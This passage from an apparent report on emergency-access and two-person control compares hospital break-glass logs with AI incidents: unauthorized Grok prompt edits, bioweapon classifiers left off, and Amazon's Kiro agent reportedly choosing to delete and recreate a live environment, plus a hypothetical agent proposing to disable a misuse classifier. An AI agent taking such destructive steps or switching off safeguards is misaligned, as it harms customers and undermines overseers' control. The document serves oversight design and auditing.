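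### Overriding a check on an action

All of these logs record people reading files. Other hospital overrides affect a patient's treatment, so they are more like a change to a live system.

In radiotherapy, the patient lies on a movable couch. Departments set a tolerance for how far the couch may be from its planned position, and staff have to override that tolerance to treat a patient when the couch is outside it. *A survey on table tolerances and couch overrides in radiotherapy* found that 86% of respondents' institutions allowed overrides. Of these, 34% typically had them daily and 28% weekly. Another 5% wrote that they were rare.

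Some institutions let a therapist override the couch limit alone, while others required several people to approve. In 39% of cases, the restrictions depended on the staff member's position. The survey asked how often overrides happened at each institution, not what share of treatments they affected, so a daily override could mean one treatment in ten or one in a hundred, depending on the size of the department. Couch overrides are also part of normal treatment, with no declared emergency. Still, the survey suggests that people can come to override a limit regularly even when they are treating a patient.

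Automated drug cabinets, which are locked machines that dispense medicines to nurses on hospital wards, offer a closer parallel to two-person control. An override lets a nurse take a drug before a pharmacist has verified the order, so it skips a second person's check. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (2025), a review of research on the cabinets, describes unnecessarily frequent overrides as a problem that many studies have examined.

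The studies it covers trace the problem to causes that would be familiar to an AI company: contradictory procedures, nurses' uncertainty about which overrides the rules allowed, and queues at the cabinets that encouraged workarounds. One suggested remedy was for doctors to write prescriptions promptly, so that nurses would not have to override the cabinet while waiting. An AI company might similarly speed up its normal approval process by having a reviewer on call for edits to prompts. Another suggestion was to make nurses state the medical reason for each override, which would help administrators find technical faults that were causing overrides.

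### Logs too long to read

Frequent use makes it difficult to review every case. At Sørlandet, spending five minutes on each exception would take about 46 hours for a single day's uses, which is full-time work for six people. Reviewing only the emergency uses would take one person about 15 minutes a day.

*Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian master's thesis by Magnussen and Stavik, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. It found that hospital staff used emergency access extensively in everyday work and that this access could override almost every security measure. In the simulated hospital, auditing the whole log was not feasible, and checking even a few per cent of the entries would have been a very large job. Magnussen and Stavik expected that a system that gave access to the people actually treating a patient would reduce the problem.

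Hospitals have tried using software to pick out the suspicious cases. Hystad describes one such trial, which Oslo University Hospital finished in 2012. The project team listed 17 patterns that might indicate snooping and tested eight of them. The software scored about 7.3 million record views and gave 150 of them an especially high score. Managers followed up 29.

It is unclear whether 29 is a reassuring number. In surveys by Andresen and Aasland and by Økland and colleagues, 13.6% to 17.6% of staff admitted reading confidential information without a professional reason. Hystad compares these figures with the trial and suggests investigating why the software found so few cases. The surveys and the trial may have covered different periods, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the software missed many cases.

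*Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* (Stark, Gewald and colleagues, 2018) describes another method, which sorts record accesses into plausible and questionable ones. It was developed with more than 60,000 accesses from a large university medical centre. Staff and outside experts checked the results by hand, and the hospital's data protection officer could then concentrate on the questionable accesses instead of a random sample.

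Logging can also discourage legitimate use. In Andresen and Aasland's survey, 5.1% of respondents had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the log would show it. In the studies by Økland and colleagues, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they needed professionally. Both figures are self-reported, and neither measures how often patients were harmed. They still support the concern that an engineer who expects blame may hesitate in a real emergency, even when the rules allow the change.

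### IT and government records

The IT and government records described earlier do not measure how often people misuse an emergency path. The Google team whose manual access fell counted only commands that a colleague had approved. GAO examined what agencies did after issuing urgent rules, not whether the rules were really urgent.

Both are still useful for comparison with the hospital logs. Google's team reduced its manual access by automating repeated work and requiring less direct methods, which addresses the problem that Røstad and Edsberg saw in Norway. GAO's figures show that incomplete follow-up is not limited to hospitals with millions of log entries.

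### How far the figures carry over

The main figures differ in what people were bypassing as well as in how often they did it.

| Record | What people bypassed | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Central Norway, one month | Normal limits on reading records | 17% of record views |
| Rikshospitalet | Normal limits on reading records | About 15% of documents opened |
| Buenos Aires, one year | Rules for reading records without giving a reason | 15% of accesses |
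| Porto, 44 months | A legal limit on reading genetic reports | 84% of reports opened |
| Sørlandet, two months | Normal limits on reading records, for any reason | 33,577 uses |
| Sørlandet, two months | The same limits, emergencies only | 180 uses |
| Radiotherapy survey | Limits on the position of the treatment table | Daily at 34% of institutions that allowed it |

Three of the records give figures between 15% and 17%. The denominators differ, and each hospital decided for itself what counted as normal access and what counted as an exception, so this range is not a natural rate of override use. If Hospital Italiano's rules had included nutrition staff, referrals and billing from the start, its 15% figure would have been closer to 13%.

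A rate means little without a definition of what it counts, as applying the Sørlandet figures to Tern shows. Over two months, the hospital's users averaged about 2.6 exceptions each per month. At that rate, Tern's 20 engineers would make more than 600 a year. If they used the emergency path as often as Sørlandet's staff used emergency access in the same two months, they would use it about three times a year between them.

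Needless use of break-glass access should also be rarer at an AI company than in a hospital, and easier to notice, though each needless change can affect every user. A clinician may open dozens of records in a shift, and any of them might belong to a patient whom the rules failed to connect with that clinician. An engineer changes production AI configuration much less often. Each change leaves a new value that colleagues can see, and a bad one may cause complaints within minutes, while somebody who reads a file without good reason usually leaves no trace outside the log.

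Hospitals also have a stronger reason to grant access. Hystad, drawing on Røstad's work, notes that hospital record systems allow access in doubtful cases, whereas most safety-critical systems refuse it.

A small workforce could raise or lower the rate. Stark and colleagues observe that privacy rules are easier to follow in a small practice, where fewer people have access and colleagues watch one another. Tern's 20 engineers would soon notice if one of them used break-glass access every week. But in a small team, the approver is more often asleep or on holiday, so people have more legitimate reasons to act alone and get more practice in doing so. A small team can at least review every case. Even 600 uses a year, at five minutes each, would take only about an hour a week, although a proper review of a threshold change would take longer.

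Published hospital figures are probably worse than average, because a researcher would learn little from a log with four entries a year. Røstad and Edsberg, for example, studied a system where exceptions were used extensively. Even so, the Norwegian figures for emergency access were low. Company figures probably look better than average, because engineers are more likely to give a talk about a fall in manual access than about a rise. Neither group is a random sample, so averaging their figures would not give a fair estimate for an AI company.

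The causes of exceptions in these records apply to AI companies better than the rates do. In Porto, Buenos Aires and Norway, people used exceptions for tasks that the normal rules should have covered, such as reading the result of a test they had ordered. Staff at an AI company could do the same if its approval process had no quick way to correct a date in a system prompt.

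## What AI developers have disclosed about bypassed review

Most public knowledge of bypassed review at AI companies comes from incidents. An incident can show how a control failed, but not how often people bypass it. Incidents that users notice are also more likely to become public.

### Two edits to Grok's system prompt

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new instruction in its system prompt, which xAI let people read. The instruction was to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Several users posted about it on X, Musk's social network, and xAI reversed the edit in response. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change in the belief that it would help, "without asking anyone at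 the company for confirmation". Babuschkin added that Musk had not been involved and that "the system is working as it should".

Keeping the prompt public helped people detect the edit, but only after it had gone live. A second approver would have seen it beforehand. In his explanation, Babuschkin did not say whether xAI had a rule requiring approval, or whether any software enforced it.

A more visibly damaging edit followed at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. For several hours, Grok made claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary and another about how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said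 the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had violated internal policies. The company did not disclose what happened to the people responsible.

xAI also said that whoever made the edit had circumvented its code review process. It made three promises, which Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts:

- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on them
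- to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review
- to set up a team that would respond to problems with Grok's answers at any hour

The second promise concerns two-person control. xAI has said it already had a review process in May, so it lacked a way to enforce that process. Google's automatic check at deployment is meant to provide that kind of enforcement.

### What became of xAI's promises

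Grok failed again within two months. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that fed into the Grok account on X. The update unexpectedly brought back old instructions, including one that told the model it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July, and the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

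Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. is 3 p.m. the next day, so xAI took at least three hours to stop the behaviour after noticing it. It is unclear whether the promised monitoring team existed by then. The company ran experiments to find which instructions were responsible, but it could have disabled the bot without knowing that.

xAI only partly kept its promise to publish its prompts. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that the instruction about political correctness did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI updated the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went live. The company did share some fixes that month. In one, which Willison quotes, xAI told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

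xAI later stopped updating the public copy of Grok's prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, dates the last update to December 2025, while xAI's GitHub page dates it to 18 November 2025. The page also shows that xAI updated other projects as recently as 10 September 2026. Grok's prompts may have stayed the same for those roughly ten months, but it is more likely that the public copy was out of date, since AI companies edit their prompts often.

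There is little evidence about xAI's promise to require review. The July failure came from a change to surrounding code, and xAI's explanation did not make clear whether a second person had approved it. A reviewer could have read the new code carefully without realizing that it would bring back old instructions. Two-person control of a prompt is effective only if the reviewer sees the full text the model will receive. Tern's deployment check, for example, could assemble the complete prompt before and after each change and show the differences, even if the engineer had edited only code.

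### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud business use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the outage lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them that person's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon normally required.

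Amazon blamed the outage on user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It called the event extremely limited, saying it affected one service in one region and led to no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorization before it acts unless users configure it differently. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reported that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything.

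These accounts conflict over whether AI was to blame, but they are compatible on access. An overly broad role would explain how an engineer could make the change without a second person's approval. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, also fits both accounts. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

In March 2026, Fortune reported that internal Amazon documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference had disappeared before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon denied that this outage had affected AWS. How much AI contributed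 is unclear from the public evidence.

In the Cost Explorer outage, an agent reportedly acted with all of an engineer's permissions. The outage affected a billing tool rather than production AI configuration, but an agent with such permissions could also change a classifier threshold.

### An agent with an engineer's elevated role

An agent makes it harder to decide who counts as the second person. Suppose that at 3 a.m. Tern's engineer asks an agent to stop the false refusals. The agent proposes switching off the misuse classifier, and the engineer accepts. This satisfies the wording of two-person control, because the agent wrote the change and the engineer approved it. But only one person has judged the change, and that person is under pressure to end the outage. Tern should treat an engineer and the agents working for them as a single author, and require approval from someone else.

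The engineer may not be a careful reviewer either. In a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, cited by TechTarget, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. SonarSource sells software for checking code, so it has an interest in that result, and committing code is not the same as changing a live system. Still, a company should not assume that people read everything an agent proposes.

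A time limit also restricts an agent less than it restricts a person. An engineer with a two-hour grant might change Tern's settings five times. An agent that made one change every ten seconds could make 720 changes in that time. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Even if an agent is no more likely than a person to get any single change wrong, it can make many more mistakes before the grant expires. Tern could limit the number of changes each grant allows as well as how long the grant lasts.

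The agent may also choose a method the engineer would never have considered. An engineer who asks for a repair probably does not expect the agent to delete the system and build a new one. If the agent has its own narrow role, such as permission only to restore the previous classifier, it cannot delete the system even if it decides that is best. Microsoft's preview feature that lets agents activate their own roles would make it possible to give an agent such a role. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, whether or not they use AI.

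After an emergency, reviewers need to know which steps the agent took and what the engineer asked it to do. If Tern's log contained only the engineer's name, reviewers might blame the engineer for a command the agent chose. They should judge separately whether it was reasonable to hand the task to an agent and whether the agent's changes should stand.

Some companies now routinely give agents this much power. In *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access was routine by May 2026. Anthropic said that better training and safeguards had made failures less likely, but it treats the damage a failure could do as a separate part of the risk. Narrowing an agent's role mainly reduces that damage rather than the likelihood of failure.

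### A classifier that did not run for eleven months

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers it uses to block help with biological weapons had not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic began releasing models with these classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges, or about 400,000 a day, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

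The blog post *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) attributes the gap to a configuration switch meant for internal testing. Turning off blocking also stopped the classifier from recording suspicious exchanges, so nobody received a list to review. Anthropic later used one of its models to scan the conversations it had kept. Staff then read 62 flagged conversations that did not come from authorized safety testing and found no misuse that had given an attacker usable help. This is reassuring, but the scan could have missed harmful exchanges and could not cover any that Anthropic had not kept.

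A company can prevent part of this problem by using separate switches for blocking and recording. If Tern's engineer had to stop the classifier from blocking requests at 3 a.m., the classifier could still score them and save the scores. By morning, reviewers would have a list of dangerous requests that Tern had answered. This would work if the classifier was only scoring harmless requests too high, but not if it had crashed completely.

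The gap also shows why public incidents are a poor sample. Users noticed both edits to Grok's prompt quickly because its answers were strange or they could read the prompt. A missing safeguard makes no difference to most users, and those who benefit from its absence have no reason to complain.

### Why none of these counts as break-glass use

None of the public accounts describes a declared emergency or a later review of an emergency use. The cases fit other categories:

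| Case | What is known about approval | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | An employee asked nobody | Unauthorized change if xAI required approval, otherwise standing unilateral access |
| Grok, May 2025 | Somebody circumvented the review process | Unauthorized change |
| Grok, July 2025 | Unclear whether anyone reviewed the update | Faulty update, with no known bypass |
| AWS, December 2025 | The engineer's role did not require approval | Role that was too broad |
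| Anthropic, May 2025 to April 2026 | Unclear who approved the setting | Safeguard left off, with no known bypass |

The February and May edits to Grok and the AWS outage therefore show gaps in two-person control, but they don't show whether emergency procedures work. A break-glass path has little value at a company with such gaps, because an employee who can edit a prompt unnoticed has no reason to declare an emergency, explain the edit and face a review.

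OpenAI's 2024 lockout had the opposite cause, since its engineers were entitled to make the change but could not reach the system.

### Rules for model weights and rules for live settings

AI developers have said more about how they protect model weights than about how they control live settings. An attacker who stole the weights could run the model elsewhere, without safeguards or monitoring, and the developer could not take them back. A changed threshold is easier to reverse, but an insider who can switch off a classifier may not need to steal the model to misuse it.

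Anthropic's two-person rule for access to weights is an example of just-in-time elevation, since access requires a stated reason and expires automatically. The 2025 report that set out the rule describes no equivalent for changing a running classifier. Anthropic did tighten its review of changes to code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure. It requires additional reviews for some changes, makes named teams responsible for critical files, and requires authors to sign their changes cryptographically. Claude helps review routine changes. Anthropic also expects outside companies that host its models to control who can approve access to model deployments, which comes closer to a rule for live systems.

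The same report excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats these protections were supposed to stop, defining them as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access to them. At the time, the standard was therefore not meant to stop a determined employee who had an approved way to get elevated access. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 policy goes further by requiring protection against insider threats and recommending that the industry guard against everyone, including the chief executive.

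That recommendation would also matter for live settings, since a reviewer may find it hard to refuse the head of the company. The Future of Life Institute raised a related concern about model releases. It recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without executives' agreement.

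Other published rules cover parts of the problem. OpenAI requires more than one person to approve access to unreleased weights, and it plans to keep break-glass access exceptional across its systems generally. Google enforces review of both code and configuration but makes allowances for iterative machine-learning work, so it is uncertain how its rules apply to the settings of its Gemini models. xAI's May 2025 promise directly covers a system prompt but does not address emergencies. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta has promised to publish a specification of how its most advanced models should behave. This would help outsiders notice when a model departs from the specification, but it would not control who can change the model's settings.

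### Prompts are easier to find than counts

Some of the settings themselves are public. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, with a history of changes, but leaves out the tool descriptions that the model receives. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their deployed models. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model.

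Readers can see from a published prompt that a company changed the wording, as they could with Grok's in February 2025, but not whether a second person approved the new version. Filter thresholds and routing rules are harder to publish because attackers could use them to find requests that narrowly escape the filter.

Counts of emergency uses and late reviews would help fill the gap. Anthropic's 2025 report listed "reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the company's continuing aims, along with better measures of how promptly it resolves them, but gave no figures for either. When xAI and Amazon explained their incidents, they did not say how often staff had changed live systems without approval. Google gives no number for its most sensitive roles either. These companies therefore cannot be compared with the hospitals whose logs researchers have studied.

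Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some details private. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company redacted its public version partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. But an annual total would reveal much less than a description of the emergency path. Tern could report that it used emergency access 14 times in a year, that reviewers judged two of those uses needless, and that one review was finished late, without telling an attacker how to get access. These totals would be more useful if Tern also reported the number of ordinary changes and the number of people with standing unilateral access.

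### What outside assessors could check

Assessors working inside a company could examine records that it will not publish. The company sets the terms that determine whether they see the records of emergency access.

Even employee-level access might not be enough, because a company may restrict its security logs to a few employees. If an assessor is there to study a model's reasoning, the company may also see no need to show them who changed a filter at night.

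METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports under a more limited arrangement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on evidence from a previous review, including passages Anthropic had redacted from a public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. With this kind of access, METR could ask how often engineers bypass approval, but it would need the records to check the answer.

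An assessor could run that check in four steps:

1. List every system through which people can use the model, including internal and contractor platforms.
2. Obtain the history of settings on each system for a chosen period, taken from the servers themselves where possible.
3. Match each change to an approval or a declared emergency use, and investigate any that have neither.
4. For each emergency use, check when the review took place and whether the reviewer was someone other than the user.

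According to *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain*, Anthropic left its contractor feedback platforms out of the scope of its February 2026 risk report while the classifiers were still not running there. An assessor who examined only the systems on the company's own list would have missed these platforms. Matching changes to approvals might also have missed the gap, because the classifiers had been off from the start and there may have been no later change to find. The assessor would also need to send test requests through each system to confirm that its safeguards were running.
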